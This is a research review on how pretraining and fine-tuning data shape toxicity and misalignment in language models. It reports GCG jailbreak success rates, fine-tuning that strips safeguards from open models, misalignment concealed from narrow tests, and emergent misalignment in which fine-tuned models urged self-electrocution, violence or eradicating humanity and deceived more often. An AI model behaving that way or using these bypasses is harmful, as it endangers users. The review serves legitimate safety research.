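The result comes from one small model and about 20 billion tokens of web text, roughly a thousandth of what some current models train on. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment and don't recommend 10% as a general figure.

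4chan is also an extreme source. Its posts have a distinctive style and are mostly hostile, so a model might easily learn a separate direction for them. Toxic text elsewhere on the web is mixed in with novels, news reports and ordinary arguments. Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1% of C4's pages as toxic in their broad sense, so the experiment compares an ordinary web corpus that already contains some toxic text with one that has a lot more. Developers considering a filter must instead decide whether to remove the toxic text that is already there.

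Perspective is a weak measure of toxicity here too. It often misses politely worded contempt, which is common in replies to ToxiGen prompts. It might also give garbled text a low score, and strong steering makes garbled text more likely. Human ratings of the steered output would help to show whether either problem affects the results.

Keeping toxic text is also risky if the safeguards can be switched off. A company that runs its own model can apply steering to every answer, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out. The untreated 4chan model scored 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues also attacked their models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the model trained only on C4 and 82% of the time on the model trained with 4chan text. With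 strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5% of 200 requests, respectively. That difference of 15 requests could be chance.

### Labelling toxic text

Labeling toxic text lets a model train on it while learning to distinguish it from other text. Suppose again that three of every 100 writers continue a sentence with an insult, and that a classifier labels 90% of those insults "bad", mislabels 1% of the civil continuations as "bad", and labels everything else "good". Only about 0.3% of the "good" continuations are insults. A model that learns these proportions will rarely produce an insult when the text it is continuing is labeled "good". Filtering with the same classifier would leave the same 0.3%, but the model would not train on the removed text.

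Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this idea on models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They used Detoxify to score the toxicity of each sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile, then put one of two markers before the sentence, depending on whether its score was above or below a threshold. To generate text, they started the model with the marker for less toxic text. Its unprompted samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same data without markers.

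Korbak and colleagues compared this method, called conditional training, with filtering and three others, including unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the tokens in toxic sentences. Conditional training gave the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to GPT-3's output, which served as a rough measure of general ability. It also worked much better when used from the start of pretraining than when added later as fine-tuning, even with 1.6 billion tokens of fine-tuning. But Detoxify supplied both the labels and the scores, so part of the thirteenfold reduction may reflect text that avoids the wording Detoxify flags without being less toxic.

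Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), notes that unlikelihood training held up better than this method against prompts designed to provoke toxic output. It also mentions later work that got good results by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data, which would reduce the work the method requires.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used ordinary sentences as labels and tested much larger models. They cut a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored them with Perspective. They added a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" to most samples scoring 0.5 or more, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" to most of those scoring below 0.1. About 35% of all samples received a label. For comparison, they trained another model on a filtered corpus, in which they replaced the 4.1% of samples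 that scored 0.5 or more with harmless ones.

The table shows the results for models with 8.3 billion parameters. Recognition is the average AUC on four tasks, such as spotting offensive text or deliberate insults. Guessing would give an AUC of 50, and a perfect score is 100.

| Pretraining data | Label added to the prompt | Toxicity probability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | None | 0.35 | 54.7 |
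| Filtered | None | 0.28 | 61.0 |
| Labelled | None | 0.30 | 61.7 |
| Labelled | Non-toxic | 0.11 | Not tested |

Most of the benefit depends on using the label in the prompt. The toxicity probability fell by about 70% with the label, but without it the labelled model was slightly more toxic than the filtered one. Prabhumoye and colleagues did not give the unlabelled model the same sentence, so some of the reduction might come from the prompt alone. A stricter filter also narrowed the gap between filtering and labelling. In a test with 357-million-parameter models, replacing every sample that scored above 0.35 lowered the toxicity probability from 0.36 to 0.23, compared with 0.15 for labelling.

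The filtered model was better at recognising offensive text than the unlabelled one, whereas Longpre and colleagues found the opposite. Replacing the removed text may have helped. The two groups also tested recognition differently, since Prabhumoye and colleagues gave the models examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. Their smaller models provide little evidence on the question, because the 357-million-parameter ones had an AUC of around 50, no better than chance, with every kind of data.

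Li and colleagues tried the same method on C4 and found a less consistent benefit. Labelling lowered the model's score from 41.40 to 18.99 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.15 to 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts. C4 may contain too little toxic text for the labels to be very informative.

Labelling also has a risk that filtering does not, because anyone can request toxic text by putting the toxic label in the prompt, as Prabhumoye and colleagues point out. Labelling keeps text that a classifier wrongly marks as toxic, but the model still learns to avoid such text when asked to be civil. Perspective's bias against African-American English would therefore still affect the model's output.

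### Rewriting toxic text

Developers can also have a language model rewrite a text to remove its hostility but keep its information. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, tried this on 100,000 message-and-reply pairs from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote the pairs using a single set of instructions, and their average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. Conversations that Gemini invented from scratch scored about the same, at 0.14.

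To test whether the information survived, Jiang and colleagues had Gemini extract facts from the original exchanges and turn them into questions. A smaller Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten exchanges answered 92% of 5,000 such questions correctly, more than it did before fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but 92% can't be taken as the share of information that survived, because the smaller model may already have been able to answer many of the questions. The test also covers only facts that Gemini extracted, and Gemini may have been more likely to preserve those when rewriting.

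The rewritten exchanges stayed almost as varied as the originals, while the invented conversations were more repetitive. Fine-tuning on the rewritten exchanges also made the smaller model sound more human. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to classify the smaller model's answers as machine-written 31% of the time, up from 4%.

Jiang and colleagues scored the toxicity of the dataset but did not report how toxic the fine-tuned model's output was. Rewriting could turn an open insult into a polite version of the same prejudice, which Perspective would probably score as less toxic. Computation is another obstacle, since rewriting a corpus can take up to about a third as much as training a model on it, although developers can reuse the rewritten text and a smaller model may be able to produce it.

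### Combining the methods

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, rewriting and labelling to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks of their subject. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Rewriting can lose facts, and the opening of this new version no longer mentions the place or the year.

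The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into educational articles about ethics. They also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text. A search procedure can use this tag when the model writes. At each step, it considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

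All the models then went through safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
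| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| The full method, with warning tags | About 8% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained only on safe pages never learns how to respond to harmful material. That would fit Li and colleagues' argument, but the increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is small enough that a second pair of models might not show it. Removing pages may also have hurt the model in other ways. The reductions further down the table are more convincing, but they are partly to be expected because the added data included thousands of examples of the behaviour that scores well on the test.

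These tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, such as fraud or hacking, and harassment is only one of the categories. A model could refuse every request and still be rude in ordinary conversation, so the results are indirect evidence about toxicity.

### When to introduce the safer text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, five of the same researchers later tested when to add the rewritten pages and refusals to the corpus. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding this material from the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The other pages each model began with were all safe.

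With ordinary sampling, the base models that began receiving the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the model that trained only on safe pages was the least safe. This agrees with the earlier result, though both come from the same group and mostly the same data. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, however, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best.

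Probes help to explain the difference. They separated safe from harmful text most accurately in models that had seen the tags from the start, yet those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling. A clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text seems to help most when a method such as steering or this search procedure uses it. The same may be true of toxicity, since the 4chan model was also more toxic than the ordinary one until Li and colleagues treated it to reduce toxicity.

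In the timing experiment, models that received the material earlier also saw more of it, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of amount. Amount can't explain all of the results, because models that saw more did not consistently do better. Introducing the material earlier did not noticeably reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% for the model that received it from the start of training and 36.1% for the model that saw only safe pages.

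### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) that even a model trained on a perfectly safe corpus could give harmful answers, because models can combine harmless facts into harmful ones. To demonstrate this, they built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They counted a sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as legitimate medical information, but counted the same fact in reverse, telling someone which drug would cause heart failure, as harmful.

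In one experiment, researchers removed all the harmful statements from a small model's training data. The model still answered harmful questions 30.6% of the time when they wrote the beginning of the answer for it, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings instead led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions dropped from 73% to 54%.

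The poor result for rewriting seems to conflict with that of Maini and colleagues. Rewriting may work better for toxicity than for dangerous knowledge, because a good rewrite of an insult removes the insult, while a warning that a drug causes heart failure still reveals the drug's name. But the main point of the experiment probably applies to toxicity too, since a model can assemble an insult from words it has learned in harmless sentences.

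Their own method inserts a short verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. A small safety classifier labels each passage as safe or unsafe and names the type of harm, and a marker that ends the text follows each unsafe passage. The model learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it judges the passage unsafe. Because each verdict refers to the preceding passage, the method works with ordinary sampling, unlike the randomly placed tags of Maini and colleagues. In the artificial world, it reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on legitimate questions.

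Li, Tang and colleagues also trained models on 100 billion tokens of real web text. The model given verdicts throughout training identified 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model given them only in post-training, but the first model also raised slightly more false alarms. The improvement in resistance to attacks held for models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

The protection depends heavily on who controls the model. After the researchers fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests when they had mixed in a few of the original training examples and prompted it to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, it complied with 79.5%. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could enforce both measures, but the developer of an open model could not.

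### Adding good examples

*Alignment Pretraining* is the most direct comparison of removing bad examples with adding good ones, although it tested for misaligned behaviour, not toxicity. Its models are larger, at 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents, lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, without any filtering, lowered it from 45% to 9%.

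The added documents described situations similar to those in the test, so the comparison somewhat favors them over filtering. But the advantage also appeared on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents, where the rate was 40% for the ordinary model, 22% after filtering and 6% with the good examples. The good examples still helped after identical post-training. When a prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on the good examples. Adding the good examples lowered average accuracy on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

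The documents often show an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A corpus designed to reduce toxicity could similarly include arguments in which someone answers an insult calmly, so that the model is trained on both the hostile language and a better response to it.

The same experiment also offers some support, at a larger scale, for what Li and colleagues proposed. The model that had seen extra documents about misbehaving AI systems was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to target, as Li and colleagues proposed for toxicity. Timing seems to matter, however, because some models that saw such documents only late in training were still worse after post-training.

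## Experiments on fine-tuning data

Language models are usually fine-tuned after pretraining, and *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether good pretraining data protects a model at that stage. Its four models had differed widely in how often they misbehaved, but after further fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four gave comparably extreme answers.

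Fine-tuning data that contains no insults can still make a language model behave badly. Researchers have produced bad behaviour by fine-tuning models on openly toxic replies, on harmful advice in civil language, and on harmless answers in an odd style.

### Why a few thousand examples are enough

The datasets in these experiments have between 200 and 24,000 examples. Six thousand examples of 300 tokens each would total 1.8 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of a 22-trillion-token corpus. This much data can be enough to change which of its existing personas a model adopts, though it is far too little to teach the model a language or a science.

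A commenter on Jonathan Bostock's research note *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) compares fine-tuning to Bayesian updating over personas. If a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of a helpful persona over a hostile one, and the hostile persona is twice as likely to give each training answer, ten answers multiply the odds of the hostile persona by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The two are then about equally likely. After 20 answers, the hostile persona is favored by about 1,000 to 1. Real training adjusts parameters in small steps and needs more examples, but the arithmetic shows how consistent evidence can overturn a strong default.

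The breadth of the change is harder to explain. A model trained on insecure code could learn only to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution, misbehaving everywhere, is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed in advance had not predicted the broad effect.

The training method may also contribute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called the rank. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) suggests that this constraint pushes models to change their general character, and reports that misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50 in tests from 2 to 512. But LoRA can't be the only cause, because Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse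 in Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same broad misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with fine-tuning that adjusted all the parameters.

### Openly toxic replies

*Inoculation Prompting* reports the most direct experiment on toxicity, which uses 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Claude Sonnet rated the replies 5.82 out of 10 for persuasiveness on average, and OpenAI's moderation service gave them an average harassment score of 0.362 out of 1. The researchers trained the base model Qwen-2-7B to write such replies and tested it on new posts.

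They mainly wanted to learn how to train on these replies without making the model toxic. They put an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" before every training post, and left it out when they tested the model. Four of the five instructions they tried led to less harassment than training without them and adding a safety instruction only in the test. The paper plots the finished models' scores, averaged over five training runs, but does not state the numbers, so the exact reduction is unknown.

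The result seems backwards until one considers what training has to change. Let b be the model's harassment score before training, e its score before training when the prompt asks for a mean reply, and d the score of the training data. If the instruction is present, the model only has to move from e to d, because the request has already produced the rest. The paper's approximate formula for the score after training, on prompts without the instruction, is

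b + k × (d − e)

where k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Take a d of 0.36 and invented values of 0.05 for b and 0.30 for e. With a k of 1, inoculated training gives a score of 0.11, while ordinary training would bring the model all the way to 0.36. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, covering 32 combinations of traits and instructions, k was usually close to 1.

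The formula predicts that the best instructions are those that make the model misbehave before training. On the Reddit data, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it worked was 0.69. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply worked better than asking for a "harassing" one, and asking for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" did not work at all. Irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" also did worse than the four successful ones, so the benefit doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

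This method is close to the labelling that Korbak and colleagues used in pretraining, except that one instruction covers the whole dataset and no classifier has to sort the examples. Labelling makes toxic text easier to request, but the inoculated model scored lower than the ordinary one when asked to be mean. It was also slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the judge rates civil replies as more convincing.

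The method has drawbacks. When the researchers applied it to civil Reddit replies, the model became worse at following instructions, and preliminary tests suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. The method can also suppress traits it wasn't meant to. In the GPT-4.1 mini test, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, presumably because playful answers tend to be warm.

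All the harassment tests used more posts from Change My View. The tests show that the model imitated its fine-tuning data, but not whether it would also insult users who made unrelated requests, such as asking for a recipe.

### Harmful answers in civil words

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes. The fine-tuned models then answered prompts unrelated to programming, including "hey I feel bored" and a question about what they would do as ruler of the world. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, or called for the eradication of humanity. Imitation cannot explain this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The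 experiment was first published in 2025 and then in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues found that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had the effect. Models they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become broadly misaligned. By contrast, the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved without being asked.

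Costa and Vicente repeated the comparison of insecure and secure code on four model families. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight standard questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
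| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

For the two GPT models, the entire drop comes from the code being insecure. Qwen3 also lost 11 points after training on secure code, about a third of its loss after training on insecure code, so fine-tuning itself caused part of its drop.

Bad advice has a similar effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions. The dataset's creators had already removed overtly harmful answers. After this fine-tuning, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to the standard questions were misaligned. After fine-tuning on good advice, the rate never exceeded 0.42%. Each rate is based on 240 answers, so a rate of 25% has a margin of error of at least five or six points, which is small compared with the gap.

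The measured rate of misalignment depends partly on how answers are scored. These experiments usually use a language model as the judge and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored existing answers, varying the judge and the treatment of scores exactly on the threshold. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore result from scoring rather than from any difference between their models.

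The choice of test questions can hide misalignment altogether. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer the prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 recipes, of which 10% to 30% were harmful recipes for fish and the rest were good recipes for other dishes. The good recipes suppressed open misalignment, but it reappeared when a prompt contained cues related to the harmful examples. A developer who dilutes a bad dataset with good data and then tests the model with only eight general questions could easily miss the misalignment.

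### How much of this is toxic language

Most of these studies report a single misalignment rate, which counts cruel insults and plans to rob a bank together. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, mostly bad advice, wrong answers and insecure code, and excluded test items on the same subject as the training data.

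For each behaviour they report the increase as a share of the increase that was possible:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The table averages their results over the eight models.

| Behaviour | Rate before | Increase in percentage points | Share of possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-human views | Under 1% | 23 | 23% |
| Toxic or abusive content | 1% | 21 | 21% |
| Discrimination | 9% | 21 | 24% |
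| Deception | 54% | 21 | 43% |
| Invented facts | 29% | 19 | 27% |
| Dangerous content | 6% | 16 | 17% |
| Excessive agreement with the user | 23% | 11 | 14% |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 6% | 5 | 5% |

By the paper's measure, deception increased twice as much as toxicity, but in percentage points the two rose equally. Deception was already so common that it had little room to increase. Toxic language is thus a substantial part of emergent misalignment, but not the main one. It also tends to rise and fall with other misaligned behavior. Results on the eight standard questions account for 76% of the variation in toxic content between fine-tuned models, compared with 28% for deception.

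The controls, nearly all of which used the same prompts with good answers, left toxic content practically unchanged (a shift of −0.001), so the increase came from the answers in the training data. One of the 13 datasets consists of deliberately evil answers, and the average therefore slightly overstates the increase for civilly worded data.

About 60% of the 400 toxicity test items ask the model for insults, hate speech or similar content, and the rest ask whether it agrees with a hateful statement from ToxiGen. An increase of 21 points therefore means that the models more often wrote abuse on request or endorsed prejudice, and it doesn't measure how often they insult people in ordinary conversations. The two judges agreed only moderately with a human labeller on toxic content, scoring 0.51 and 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those scores are based on one person's labels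 for a few dozen answers at most.

Ministral-3-14B reached 64% of the possible increase in toxic content, while two of the most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, reached 5% and 0%. Newer models may be more robust, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8's result could also be explained by LoRA reaching the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Training settings probably matter as well. In this study, insecure code led to almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, which is very different from what Costa and Vicente found. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once.

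### Harmless answers in an unusual style

If harmful content in a polite style can make a model toxic, harmless content in a rude style might too. A researcher writing as megasilverfist tested this in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. The training data was about 2,000 helpful answers on Wikipedia topics, which a language model rewrote to include plenty of swearing. Two models checked the rewrites and rejected any that were hostile to the reader, added speculation or disparaged a people or place.

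Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on these answers, swore in reply to the standard questions and sometimes became hostile. It answered "hey I feel bored" by calling the user a coward in crude terms, although the filters were meant to keep hostility towards readers out of the training data. Another answer described a woman in degrading sexual language and asked for help finding her. Fine-tuning a model on swearing can evidently also lead it to insult people, as one would expect if a model that learns to swear picks up other habits of people who swear a lot.

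It is unclear how often this happened. The author read the 75 answers that the judge rated worst and considered only ten clearly malicious and two merely selfish. A model trained on the original, polite answers produced no malicious ones. Many of the other low-rated answers were crude but harmless, such as a profanity-filled introduction to the Svalbard seed vault, which scored 10 out of 100. The judge kept marking down profanity even after the author told it to ignore tone. Without a correction for this, the experiment would have greatly exaggerated the damage.

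Even the malicious answers seemed different from those of insecure-code models. The author compares them to the behaviour of an unpleasant person, whereas models trained on insecure code tend to act like a cartoon villain. *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, a follow-up by megasilverfist, reports that the two kinds of training also change the models' activations in different ways. The distinction is plausible, but one small model, with output read mainly by one person, is weak evidence for a general claim.

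Bostock used training data further removed from harmful content, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano on 200 correct answers with a scatological theme, for example that a farmer might improve crop yields with manure. In 200 answers to each of the eight standard questions, the model occasionally made harmful suggestions, such as mixing household cleaning products or hacking into government systems. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions did so much less often.

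The control is not quite fair, since the model's loss started at about 6 on the scatological answers and about 3 on the ordinary ones. Both ended near 1, so the scatological training changed the model more. However, a high starting loss alone doesn't seem to explain the misalignment. A commenter rewrote the answers in mystical language, so that the farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The loss started even higher, at about 7, but the model did not become as misaligned.

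In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Woodruff found that training several models to express unpopular preferences in art, music and similar areas also made them misaligned, while training models on popular preferences did not. Woodruff attributes the effect to the preferences' unpopularity.

Gupta and colleagues repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,200 answers per model.

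| Training data | Examples | Coherent answers | Misaligned among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 5,000 | 918 | 54 (5.9%) |
| Scatological answers | 200 | 1,039 | 47 (4.5%) |

The gap between the two is within the margin of error. Gupta and colleagues note that both rates are similar to the 4.0% another study found after training on misaligned code. But this retest had no control group with ordinary answers, and a researcher behind the original emergent misalignment experiment commented on Bostock's note that even benign fine-tuning can produce 1% to 2% on these questions. The odd data therefore probably adds a few percentage points. None of these experiments counted toxic language separately, so apart from the profanity study they offer little evidence about insults.

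### Ordinary data and weaker refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) showed in *What Is in Your Safe Data?* that fine-tuning on ordinary examples with nothing harmful in them can weaken a model's safety training, so that it complies with harmful requests it would previously have refused. This is closer to Betley and colleagues' compliant models than to emergent misalignment. Such a model would more readily write an insulting message when asked, but would not necessarily become rude to other users.

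*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which attributes emergent misalignment to personas represented inside the model, also reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten training steps on benign human-written text. By contrast, the control models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned on good answers behaved slightly better on average than the original models. The risk from harmless fine-tuning seems to depend on the data and the settings, and developers can check for it by rerunning their safety tests afterwards.

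### When the same answer has a different effect

What a model learns from an answer depends on the request as well as on the answer's content and style. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes some models malicious when the user wanted working code, but not when the request presents the insecure code as educational. A model trained on toxic Reddit replies is less toxic if the training prompts asked for such replies. In both cases, only the request differs. A good teacher would include a security hole in a lesson on security, but putting the same hole in an unsuspecting customer's code suggests malice or indifference. These results fit Marks and colleagues' proposal that training on an answer strengthens the character likely to have given it.

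Fine-tuning data is hard to screen with a toxicity classifier, which would flag most of the Reddit replies and probably most of the profane answers, including the helpful ones. It would pass the insecure code, the subtly harmful medical advice and the unpopular opinions about music, all of which can make a model misbehave more broadly. A reviewer would have to read each answer with its prompt and consider what kind of speaker would respond that way.

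Fine-tuning models on web pages written by people about villains, domination and similar themes did not reliably cause emergent misalignment in experiments by Vetter and colleagues. When a language model rewrote the same material as questions and answers, fine-tuning on it clearly changed the models' behaviour. Either the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing could be responsible, and the experiment does not separate them. Vetter and colleagues add that a language model wrote every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. The Reddit replies, which people wrote, can make a model toxic in the setting it was trained on, but nobody has yet shown that they cause the broader effect.

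## Personality and writing style as predictors of toxicity

Toxicity classifiers miss much of the fine-tuning data that makes models misbehave, because the harm comes from the kind of speaker the answers suggest. Psychologists have long measured personality, so developers might hope to screen training text by the personality it conveys.

Discussions of personality and toxicity often confuse three claims: that people with certain traits write more toxic text, that a model told to play a certain personality writes more toxic text, and that training on text that conveys a certain personality makes a model more toxic. Each could be true without the others. A cruel person can write politely, and a model that becomes rude when a prompt tells it to be quarrelsome may be following instructions. Only the claim about training bears directly on the choice of data, and it has the least evidence.

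### Traits, questionnaires and text

Psychologists usually describe personality by scoring people on a handful of traits. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods). HEXACO, a later model, has six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The main addition is honesty-humility, and people who score low on it tend to flatter others to get what they want and to feel entitled to special treatment.

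The Dark Triad consists of three antagonistic traits: narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and weak empathy). Some researchers add everyday sadism and call the set the Dark Tetrad. These traits overlap, and people who have them tend to score low on agreeableness and honesty-humility.

Researchers usually measure personality traits with a questionnaire, in which people rate how well statements such as "I deserve to receive special treatment" describe them. A developer cannot send one to the unknown writers of billions of web pages, and would have to infer their traits from the text. The simplest tools count words. LIWC, a widely used dictionary, sorts words into categories such as negative emotion, and a formula turns the counts into a trait score. Other tools are classifiers trained on texts by people who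 have taken a questionnaire. Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues review this work in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*. They find that such tools predict the Big Five traits with reasonable accuracy in some studies, but they find little evidence that the tools can do the same for dark traits.

### Dark traits and Reddit comments

Cerulli and colleagues tested the link between traits and toxicity directly. They recruited American Reddit users through a crowdsourcing site, gave them a questionnaire on dark traits and trolling, and collected their comments with their consent. After checks on activity and attention, 114 people remained, who had written 56,892 comments. Perspective scored each comment for toxicity.

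The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. "Successful psychopathy" is the questionnaire's name for a mixture of Machiavellianism and cold, controlled psychopathy.

| Questionnaire scale | How often people said they post uncivil comments | Average toxicity of their comments | Toxicity of their most toxic comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Sadistic cruelty | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
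| Rage when denied recognition | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Grandiose entitlement | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Trolling | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

People with darker traits were more likely to admit to incivility, but their comments were hardly more toxic. None of the correlations with Perspective's scores remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest correlation with average toxicity, 0.15, would account for only about 2% of the variation between people. The paper's abstract calls sadistic and psychopathic tendencies the traits "most strongly associated with overtly toxic language", which is accurate only as a ranking of weak correlations.

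The study doesn't rule out a modest link. With 114 people, a single correlation must reach about 0.18 to be distinguishable from chance, and only 13 participants scored high on sadistic cruelty. Errors by Perspective and dishonest answers to the questionnaire would also weaken any real correlation. Under the same conditions, though, answers to one question about how often people post uncivil comments did better, with a correlation of 0.34 with the median toxicity of what they wrote. Reports of being the target of such comments did almost as well, at 0.32, which suggests that much toxic writing comes from mutual quarrels.

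The results for text-based tools are even less encouraging for corpus screening. Cerulli and colleagues applied published word-count formulas for the Dark Triad to the comments and compared the results with the questionnaire scores. The psychopathy formula correlated at −0.03 with successful psychopathy, and the narcissism formula at −0.04 with grandiose entitlement. The Machiavellianism formula reached 0.20 with one scale, which was also not significant after correction. Some mismatch is expected because the formulas target a more impulsive kind of psychopathy than the questionnaire does. However, a developer would have only the text, and the text-based scores barely match the traits they are supposed to measure.

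Toxic comments may depend more on circumstances than on the writer's personality. *Dynamics of online hate and misinformation* ran a hate speech classifier over more than a million comments on Italian YouTube videos and found no group of "pure" haters. The hateful comments seemed to come from regular users who were occasionally provoked, especially when they commented among their opponents. Longer discussions were also more toxic. If the same holds for the rest of the web, filtering out unpleasant writers would miss much of the toxic text.

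### Hate forums and personality-disorder forums

Other research compares whole communities. *Topological data mapping of online hate speech, misinformation, and general mental health* (Alexander and Wang, 2025) uses 1,000 posts from each of 54 Reddit forums. Some were known for hate speech or misinformation, 34 were for people with psychiatric disorders, and six were ordinary forums for comparison. An OpenAI model turned the text into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

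The researchers trained a classifier on posts from the disorder forums and the ordinary forums, then gave it 218 long texts made by joining posts from the hate forums. The classifier had no label for hate speech, so it assigned each text to the closest match among 17 disorder categories and the ordinary forums. It assigned 79.8% of the texts to a disorder. The most common were narcissistic personality disorder (39.0%) and schizoid personality disorder (24.3%), a condition marked by emotional detachment.

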